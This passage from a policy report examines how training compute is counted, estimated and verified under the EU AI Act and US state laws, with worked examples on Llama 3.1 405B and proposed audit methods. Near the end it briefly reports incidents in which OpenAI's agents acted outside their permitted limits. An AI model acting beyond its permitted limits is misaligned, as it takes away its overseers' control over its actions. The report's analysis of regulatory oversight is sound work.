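The other test case is Tülu 405B, a language model that the research institute AllenAI refined by preference training. AllenAI collected answers to a set of prompts from outside models and from Tülu itself, and had another capable model grade them. It then trained Tülu on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. This training also required calculating how likely an unchanged copy of Tülu, called the reference model, was to produce each answer.

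Under the two questions, the final training step counts, and so do the reference model's calculations, which are useless for training any other model. The compute used to produce prompts, answers and grades does not count, because another developer could reuse them. The counted operations total about 5 × 10^20 (eight operations per parameter per token, for 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens). Training the original model took about 4 × 10^25 operations, so preference training adds roughly one part in 80,000. Even if generating the answers took a hundred times as many operations as the final step, it would add only about 0.1%, so leaving it out would barely change the total.

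The second question, whether the inputs are specific to the model and depend on its state, doesn't clearly separate the two cases. Some of the answers used for Tülu came from the model itself, just as AlphaGo Zero's moves came from AlphaGo Zero. Erben and colleagues treat the answers as reusable and the moves as specific to the program. That may be right in both cases, but a developer whose model produces valuable solutions during reinforcement learning could argue either way.

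Tülu also shows that small amounts of compute can matter. Average scores rose from 58.2 to 61.2, a gain Erben and colleagues call marginal, but they warn that training with so little compute can sharply improve particular abilities relevant to systemic risk. They would therefore let a regulator ask about items below 20%.

The 20% allowance can put a model below a threshold that its true total exceeds. Erben and colleagues set the allowance slightly above the margin of error in the estimates themselves, which does no harm when a model is far from the threshold. But at a threshold of 10^26, a developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^26 could leave out 19% and arrive at 9.7 × 10^25. Any model with a true total under 1.25 × 10^26 could fall below the threshold in this way.

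### When the counting rule decides

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, including rollouts, and 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data with one of its earlier models. It keeps the synthetic data private and trains on a tenth of it. The table gives the total in units of 10^25, so the states' threshold of 10^26 appears as 10.

| Counting rule | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Total |
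|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, data kept private | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| EU guidelines, data made public | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| State laws, synthetic data treated as part of training | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| State laws, listed items only | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Synthetic data counted, but only the samples used | 7 | 2 | 0.15 | 9.15 |
| Erben and colleagues' two questions | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

In the EU, the provider has the same duties whether the count is 9 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26, because both are far above the 10^25 threshold. The state threshold is 10^26, so the developer has a frontier model, and duties for it, only at the higher count. The same company could truthfully report 1.05 × 10^26 to the European Commission and treat the model as below 10^26 in California.

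Even under a rule that counted synthetic data, the 20% allowance would let the developer leave either synthetic data (14% of the total) or reinforcement learning (19%) untracked, though not both. Either omission would bring the counted total below 10^26.

California and New York could each settle whether synthetic data counts, but by different routes. California's first annual review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether developers can tell before training begins. Synthetic data is hard for outsiders to verify, which might lead the department to recommend leaving it out. Gluck notes that New York's law lets its regulator make rules directly. If the regulator decided to count synthetic data, the model in the example would be a frontier model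 in New York, while its status in California would remain open under the same wording.

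## How is training compute calculated, and how accurate is the result?

Developers calculate the number of in-scope operations from records such as chip-hours or the amount of text the model processed, rather than counting each operation. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways of doing this, but providers may use any method they believe gives an accurate enough result. The three US state laws don't specify a method.

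### The two formulas

A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, and L the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, from the manufacturer's data sheet. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s that run for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the EU threshold.

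An architecture-based estimate leaves out the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model needs. A model learns through repeated full passes. In the forward pass it makes a prediction, and in the backward pass the training software works out how each parameter should change. Training compute is the number of full passes multiplied by the operations in each. For some large language models, the European Commission accepts a shortcut:

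C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold for general-purpose models. A developer who counted each token only once would get about a hundredth of the threshold.

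### Where the 6 comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. For each token in the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter.

The backward pass does two such calculations for each parameter. One multiplies the error by the parameter and adds the product to a sum, which carries the error back to the previous layer. The other multiplies the error by the parameter's input from the forward pass and adds the product to a tally, which shows how to change the parameter. Each calculation takes two operations, so the backward pass takes four, and the forward pass's two bring the total to six. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues likewise argue in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* that the backward pass often takes about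 twice as many operations as the forward pass. A frozen parameter takes only four operations across both passes because it needs no tally.

The shortcut leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the same text. Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer. The chipmaker NVIDIA gives a figure of 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one full pass of Llama 3.1 405B over 8,192 tokens. That is about 6.5 operations per parameter per token, so at this length the shortcut is about 8% too low.

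The European Commission tries to exclude the cases where attention matters by limiting the shortcut to large, dense models. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A footnote defines a large model as one with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Practically every language model meets this definition. For an input of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and Llama has 405 billion parameters.

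The footnote probably contains an error. The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) for the shortcut, and that paper compares one twelfth of the input length with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). Llama's width is 16,384, which is 24 times one twelfth of 8,192 tokens but only 1.5 times one twelfth of 131,072. By the paper's method of counting, attention adds about 4% to the operations at the shorter length and about two-thirds at the longer one. A provider that trained mostly on very long texts could meet the Commission's test and still report far too little compute.

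### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta published unusually full details of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can try both formulas on it. For the architecture-based estimate, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters, and *Llama 3.1*, a set of technical notes on the model, gives 15.6 trillion training tokens. The shortcut yields 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training compute budget in Meta's paper.

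Meta trained on long texts only towards the end, for about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. Erben and colleagues included attention in a more detailed calculation and got 4.06 × 10^25. The shortcut's result is about 6% lower.

For the hardware-based estimate, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's figures, gives N × L as 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. (The page also gives 39.3 million hours, but that covers three models of different sizes and would inflate the result by 27%.) The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format that Meta used. At that speed, 30.84 million chip-hours would amount to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, more than the American threshold. No real run reaches its chips' peak, because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other chips, so the result depends on utilisation.

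An outsider has to assume a utilization rate, the share of the chips' peak performance that training achieves. Sevilla and colleagues recommend 30% for language models, with some uncertainty. The European Commission uses 50% in its worked examples, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range. Meta measured 38% to 43% for the main set-ups it used, and 41% for ordinary training on 16,384 chips.

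| Utilisation | Source of the figure | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Bottom of Erben and colleagues' range | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 30% | Sevilla and colleagues' recommendation | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 37% | Meta's 41%, reduced for 10% lost time | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 41% | Meta's measurement on 16,384 chips | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 50% | The Commission's worked examples | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 60% | Top of Erben and colleagues' range | 6.6 × 10^25 |

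The 37% row allows for time when the chips were booked but not training. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so if the chip-hours include the interruptions, 37% is a low estimate. Using 37% gives almost exactly the same total as Erben and colleagues' detailed count.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. NVIDIA calculates utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model needs for a batch of text, which is an architecture-based count, by the number the chips could have done in the same time at peak speed. If a developer puts this utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result is mostly the developer's own architecture-based count. The two methods are independent only when the utilisation figure comes from another source, and it is then usually an assumption.

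The "utilisation" that common monitoring tools report can also mislead, because it is the share of time in which a chip was doing any work. It can be close to 100% while the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. A developer who put 95% into the formula would get 1.04 × 10^26 for Llama, more than twice the true figure and over the American threshold.

### How much the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both, drawn from an Epoch database. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one set of estimates on the other explained about 90% of the variation (R-squared of 0.897).

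The R-squared is weaker evidence of agreement than the average, because notable AI models differ in training compute by factors of thousands or more. Over such a range, two methods can correlate strongly while disagreeing twofold on many individual models. The standard deviation is more informative about single cases. Erben and colleagues treat 1.4 as the higher estimate divided by the lower, so no ratio can be less than 1. If every ratio lay between 1 and 2 and the average was 1.4, the standard deviation could not exceed about 0.5. The reported figure is higher, so at least one pair must differ by more than a factor of two, although the study elsewhere gives two as the maximum, citing earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues. The sample also leaves out developers who disclose little, so it can't show how well the methods agree on their models.

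To reduce the disagreement, Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 18% above the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is about 18% above the mean. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by oversight. The choice hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but when they differ by a factor of two, the harmonic mean is about 6% lower than the geometric mean.

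Averaging the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates helps if neither is clearly better, but for Llama it makes the result less accurate. The architecture-based estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the hardware-based estimate is 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the Commission's 50% utilization. Their geometric mean, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 12% above the detailed count, while the architecture-based estimate alone is only 6% below it.

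Researchers also disagree about which method to prefer. In *Estimation*, its guide to filling in its database, Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually need an assumed utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design or dataset size. Both positions make sense, because Epoch is an outsider that has to guess the utilisation, whereas a developer reporting to a regulator can measure it.

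The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate before training is finished. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, a provider whose true total is 4 × 10^25 could report anything from about 3.1 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. Two providers with identical runs could therefore report acceptable figures that differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

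Despite the margin, a provider should use its best estimate rather than the lowest number in its range. If that estimate is 1.1 × 10^25, the provider should use that figure even though the true total might be below the threshold.

### Where each method breaks down

The architecture-based shortcut is least accurate for mixture-of-experts models, because it counts every parameter even though the model uses only some of them for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives 1.2 × 10^26, above every threshold in force, while counting only the active ones gives 6 × 10^24, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend the lower count, since inactive parameters aren't used in the computation. The Commission avoids the problem by limiting the shortcut to dense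 models and offering only the general formula for other designs.

Long reasoning rollouts make the shortcut undercount compute and the other method overcount it. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, but the shortcut leaves this out because it counts only the tokens that the model trains on. If a model writes ten attempts of equal length for each one it learns from, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each training token and training takes another six, so the shortcut counts six of the 26.

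The hardware-based method captures rollouts, since they use chip time, but it tends to overstate them. During rollouts, a model writes one token at a time, so its chips spend more time waiting for data than in pre-training. A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation to both stages would count operations that never happened. Few developers have published enough detail to show how large either error is, and Erben and colleagues say they have limited insight into this kind of training.

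When a developer trains on several kinds of chip, the European Commission tells it to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each kind. This works only if all the chips run for the same length of time. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s run for 30 days, and 10,000 older chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s run for 90 days, calculating each group separately and adding them gives about 4.9 × 10^25 operations at peak speed. Using the average speed for all 20,000 chips over 90 days gives about 10^26, twice as much. To avoid this error, the Commission tells developers to split the run into periods with a constant number of chips, calculate each one, and add up the results. This requires records of which chips were running when.

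The estimate also depends on the number format. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so using the 8-bit figure for 16-bit training doubles the estimate. If a chip does 16-bit training and 8-bit generation at the same time, the usual utilisation readings can't separate the two. Erben and colleagues would then use the faster 8-bit speed and accept that the result may be too high.

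Even frequent interruptions can have a fairly small effect on a compute estimate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama 3.1 405B stopped 466 times during 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpectedly. Faulty chips were the most common cause. Engineers restart a run from its last saved state, so the chips repeat some of the work. A hardware-based estimate may include the repeated work and the idle time, while an architecture-based one leaves out both. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced Llama's utilisation by only about 1%. Even if the total had included all the time Meta lost, the error would have been under about 11%. A developer that discarded a week of training and went back to an earlier version would have a larger gap between the two estimates, and would also have to decide whether to count the lost week.

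Software can do some of this counting, but it makes mistakes. Hobbhahn used a profiler, a program that records what a chip does, to measure utilisation for various models on a single older NVIDIA chip. Most results fell between 30% and 75%, but two designs came out below 4%. He found this implausible and concluded that the profiler had probably miscounted one type of layer. The profiler also showed signs of overcounting and undercounting elsewhere.

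### Estimates by outsiders

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database. Otherwise, Epoch estimates it from what the developer has disclosed about the model's size and data, or about the chips and the length of training. Epoch has little information on utilisation. In its analysis of compute growth, it found weak evidence that utilisation had risen over time, but called the data poor and left the trend out of its main results.

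GPT-4 shows how wide an outside estimate can be. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, each with a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. They also say that frontier training runs usually last two to four months. Two months at 20% utilisation would give about 0.8 × 10^25 operations, and four months at 60% about 4.7 × 10^25, so an outsider who knew only the chip count could not tell whether GPT-4 was above the EU threshold. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 lies well inside that range, and narrowing the range requires information about the run itself.

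Epoch AI labels each entry by how uncertain it is. It has defined these labels as 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, so the true value should fall outside the range about one time in ten. The table applies each label to a model that Epoch estimates at 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Epoch's label | Accurate within a factor of | Range for an estimate of 3 × 10^25 | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
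|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not |
| Likely | 10 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Speculative | 30 | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 | Uncertain | Uncertain |

These estimates are accurate enough to show that compute has grown by several orders of magnitude in a decade, but for most models near a legal threshold, they can't show whether the model is above or below it.

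Disclosure of training compute has not kept up with the laws that depend on it. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reporting training compute was unusual, and that DeepSeek was the only company releasing reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Even Meta's paper on Llama, which they cite as an example of good documentation, lacks a timeline and a full account of the training data.

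The leading American developers do not appear to have published comparable accounts of their flagship models of 2025 and 2026, and the laws don't require them to. Providers in the EU must document training compute, training time and energy use and give this information to the authorities on request, but they need not publish it. The transparency reports required by the American state laws do not have to include a compute figure.

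### When the error matters

Any plausible utilisation assumption puts Llama 3.1 405B above the EU threshold and below the American one, because every estimate in the table above lies between 10^25 and 10^26.

Because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error, a provider that reports between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could have a true total above or below the EU threshold. If a developer's largest run grows four- to fivefold each year, as frontier runs did until 2024, its newest models pass through that range in about five months. Most frontier developers would therefore have only one or two models in it. A smaller developer that keeps its models just under the threshold could stay in the range for years.

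Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 million H100-hours, about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The total is 8.5 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation and 1.07 × 10^26 at 50%. The state laws would treat it as a frontier model only at the higher figure, and the developer would have no obligations for it at the lower one. All three laws leave the choice of utilisation figure to the developer.

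## Can a regulator check the figure a developer reports?

No regulator appears to have published, audited or openly challenged a developer's training compute figure. Developers report these figures to the European Commission in confidence, and the three US state laws don't require them to report the figures to anyone. Checks could range from comparing two calculations to placing auditors inside the company. The simplest checks catch mistakes, but a developer can pass them by falsifying its records consistently.

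### What developers report now

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run, so the figure in a notification is usually a forecast. The provider reports the figure to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it made the estimate.

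A provider whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't notify anyone, but it must keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its life and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed the threshold. The Commission therefore hears from the providers that already accept they are over it. The figures most worth checking, those just under 10^25, stay in the providers' files until an official requests them.

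The Commission's guidelines specify only two items for a notification, the compute figure and the method. Erben and colleagues recommended adding the chips allocated to each phase of training, the expected utilisation, the number format, the assumptions behind the estimate, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timetable. A regulator could use these to redo the calculation.

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. A company that wrongly puts its model at 0.9 × 10^26 operations would not have to hire an auditor, so no required audit would catch the mistake.

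*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical way to confirm them. The comparison is loose for the UK, which has no compute threshold. The Commission keeps what it receives confidential, so it may have questioned a provider's figure in private.

### Five checks, from least to most intrusive

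| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Chip records; model size and amount of data | A ratio, normally no more than about 2 | Whether the developer falsified both |
| Requesting training records | Chip allocations, measured utilisation, schedules, logs | A total that the regulator can recalculate | Work that the developer left out of the records |
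| Cloud providers' usage records | Chip types, chip-hours, network layout | A ceiling on the customer's compute | How much of it went into one model |
| On-site auditors | Internal systems, code, interviews with staff | An account that the auditors have compared with the original records | Work on machines outside the company |
| Proof of training | Saved copies of the model, its data and its code | Confirmation that samples of the training took place | Compute used to produce the training data |

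Honest hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They give no rule for gaps between two and ten, which can matter near a threshold. If one method gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the other gives 0.9 × 10^25, the estimates differ by a factor of 3.3, and only the first puts the model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

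The bigger weakness is that both estimates come from the same developer, which could understate them by the same proportion. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing the two can't detect fraud. Providers also choose their own method, so the Commission receives only one estimate by default and would have to ask for the inputs to the other.

Electricity use could supply a third estimate. Suppose each chip uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. A developer that reports 10 million chip-hours should then have used about 10 million kilowatt-hours, so it would need to explain a figure of 30 million. This check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. The AI Act lets providers document "known or estimated" energy consumption, and an estimate based on chip-hours can't be used to check those chip-hours. Ansari adds that a building's meter can't separate AI training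 from other heavy computing.

A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores by applying scaling laws in reverse. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. The developer wouldn't have to disclose any secrets, but better data or training methods can also raise a score, so a surprisingly high score is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the developer underreported compute.

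Once training is over, a regulator can request logs to replace the forecasts in the notification. Changing the reported total is harder if the developer must also change the dates of the run, the chip allocations, the failure reports and the saved copies of the model so that they all still agree. But the developer chooses what to record. If it ran part of the work under another project's name, the remaining records might still look consistent.

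**Cloud usage records.** Ansari says cloud companies' billing records can be used for monitoring now, but Erben and colleagues point out that these records give only an upper bound on the size of a training run.

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 90 days. At 40% utilisation they would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reports using 0.9 × 10^25 to train a model and attributes the rest to experiments and customer service, the billing records are consistent with its claim, whether or not it is true. The records put an upper limit on training compute, but a limit so far above the reported figure does little to help a regulator detect under-reporting.

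The records are much more useful for clearing a developer. If it rented the same chips for only 11 days, it could not have reached 10^25 on them even at peak speed. This supports a voluntary arrangement that Erben and colleagues suggest, in which developers would ask their cloud companies to supply the records as proof of compliance. Developers with small runs would have a reason to do so.

Software can lower the ceiling by identifying which jobs were training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Knowing that a job was training also doesn't show which model it trained. The whole approach is weaker when the developer owns its data centres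 or belongs to the same company as its cloud provider.

**On-site auditors.** Erben and colleagues note that a regulator or trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify a figure without relying on the provider's disclosures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development, proposes giving auditors the kind of internal access that privileged employees have, so that they can check how a company divides its compute between customers and research. The same access would let them trace a model's history through the job records and question the engineers who trained it.

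The proposal also mentions a cheaper alternative, in which the government interviews and protects whistleblowers and harshly penalizes false claims. This could work for training compute because a large run involves many people, any of whom might know that the reported total is wrong. But unlike an audit, it depends on someone coming forward.

The most ambitious technical methods would confirm a compute count without trusting the developer's records. NVIDIA's H100 chip already has counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Proposed replacements include thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip, or a separate tamper-proof processor that monitors everything the chip does. There are no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that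 chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

In one design for a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them. A checker picks some intervals at random, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 randomly chosen intervals would expose at least one fake about 95% of the time.

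If the run is divided into 1,000 intervals, those 60 make up 6% of it. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the checker would have to repeat about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The checker would also need the developer's code, data and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in the study.

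Even a perfect proof would not cover all the compute that the EU's definition counts. An unbroken series of copies, from random starting parameters to the released model, would rule out hidden pre-training, but it would show only the updates to the parameters. The definition also counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data. That data would appear in the series as ordinary training data, and the operations would not appear at all.

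### Accounting for all of a company's compute

These checks all start with a claim about one model, whereas *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) starts with everything a company's chips do. Its proposal is meant to confirm that a company has moved compute away from making its models more capable, which the company might promise to do as part of a slowdown.

The company would first log every job, measured in chip-hours. Each entry for research and development would record who owns the job, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs it started. Entries for inference would record the model, the user and the number of tokens. They would also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep it.

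Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. AI classifiers would do some of the sorting and people the rest. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

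The company would publish the share of its compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. The auditor would verify the disclosure. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute, serving customers takes 19%, customer use that the company later trains on takes 2%, and 7% is idle.

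The advantage of this approach is that the hours must add up. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Meta used about 31 million to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a company of that size could not hide a similar run in two weeks without mislabelling nearly everything its chips did. Spread over a year, the same run would be about 3.5% of the company's chip-hours and much easier to miss.

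Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could use computers outside the log, or classify capabilities work as something else. Executives could deceive the auditor, and staff could conspire without the executives' knowledge. Companies could also make errors without intending to deceive, since the line between kinds of research is blurred and a company under pressure will tend to interpret it in its own favour.

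They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under this pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, so it is better read as a target than as a measured accuracy. An error of 6% would be a good result for verifying a slowdown, where the question might be whether capabilities work fell from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

It would be much less useful at a legal threshold. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could have about 2 million chip-hours in doubt every two weeks. At 40% utilisation that is about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks.

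The log also doesn't directly give a model's training compute. It records chip-hours, so someone would have to add utilisation data. The proposed entries for research jobs have no field for the model, so an auditor would have to follow the links between jobs to find which ones contributed to it. But those links, and the separate entries for inference, would make it easier to count rollouts and synthetic data, which are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

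Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, so that false statements carry a legal risk, and later move them to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial reports. SB 53 does not require companies to include this information, so the first step would be voluntary.

### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission, through its AI Office, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can require documents and information from a provider, evaluate the model, demand changes, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Act's maximum fine also applies to a provider that ignores a request or answers it falsely, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

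If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that has passed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from when the model passed the threshold, so failing to notify does not legally delay them.

The AI Office can go beyond paperwork and evaluate a model only to check compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces that part of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand the model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters), and access to the infrastructure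 that hosts it. This access may extend to everything the provider's employees can see.

These rules are mainly for testing what a model can do, but they would also help a regulator check reported compute. An expert with the weights can count the parameters and see whether the model is dense, which provides half of the inputs to the architecture-based formula. The weights don't show the number of training tokens, so the expert would still need the training records. The regulation's list of types of access is open-ended, and the Commission could argue that employee-level access includes those records. However, the infrastructure that hosts a model for users may be different from the cluster that trained it.

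Amendments in July 2026 clarified the AI Office's powers to inspect remotely and on site, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* links these powers to AI systems within the AI Office's remit, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. An inspector could therefore visit a company about its chatbot, but it isn't clear that the visit could also cover how much compute the company used to train the model.

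### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set, about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, went to companies that the Commission has not named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

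Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October, links the 30 companies to safety and security. It adds that some of them are Chinese and that the requests do not establish any breach. The Commission was still reviewing the replies at the time.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. The closest is from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, who reports that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk. Compute is central to both sets of criteria. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office therefore relied on the classification in its requests, but there is no sign that it tested the figures behind it.

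Incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits have drawn the Commission's attention elsewhere. A spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, so that it doesn't have to depend on providers' statements.

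The Commission is therefore investing in independent checks of behaviour and capability before independent checks of compute. This order is reasonable for models already on the market, because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute if the tests raise concerns. It doesn't help with a model still in training, for which the provider's forecast may be all the Commission has.

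The AI Office has also opened a channel for people who work with providers to report violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This may be the most useful of the new tools for checking compute figures, because an insider can expose a falsified figure even when all the documents agree.

### Can one regulator rely on another's check?

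Even if the Commission verified a figure, other governments would have trouble using its work. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may not disclose business secrets from its proceedings, and the experts it appoints must commit to confidentiality. A detailed compute count could reveal the size of a developer's cluster, its budget and perhaps the size of its model. Officials in California or South Korea might learn that the Commission had classified a model as posing systemic risk, but they would not normally see the evidence.

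A developer could solve this by giving the same file to every regulator or agreeing that they may share it. Companies often do this when several competition authorities review the same merger. A developer whose figures are sound might agree, to avoid answering the same questions repeatedly, but one with something to hide would have little reason to.

Distance also makes a reported figure harder to check. The Commission can send questions to a developer in California or Beijing because the AI Act applies to providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and conclude that the Commission would need either to enforce EU law abroad or to cooperate with foreign governments, such as that of the United States.

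Neither the US federal government nor California's attorney general currently has a verified compute figure to share with the Commission. The federal government no longer requires developers to report their compute, and developers do not submit a compute figure under the California law that the attorney general enforces.

Even with full cooperation, a check that is enough for one regulator may not be enough for another. Suppose the Commission establishes that training a model took at least 5 × 10^25 operations. The Commission has no reason to pursue the exact total, because the model is already well over the EU threshold, but California needs to know whether the total was above 10^26. Even an exact total might not be enough, because it might include compute used to generate private synthetic data, which California's law may not count. California would then need the breakdown by activity,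 which is the part of the file most likely to contain trade secrets.

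## Can a regulator find a training run that was never reported?

To find a training run that was never reported, a regulator has to start from the world's AI chips and work out whether anyone used enough of them, for long enough, on one model. A reported figure would give it a company, a model and some records to start from. Because most data centres are outside Europe, the European Commission would usually be looking in places where it has no inspectors.

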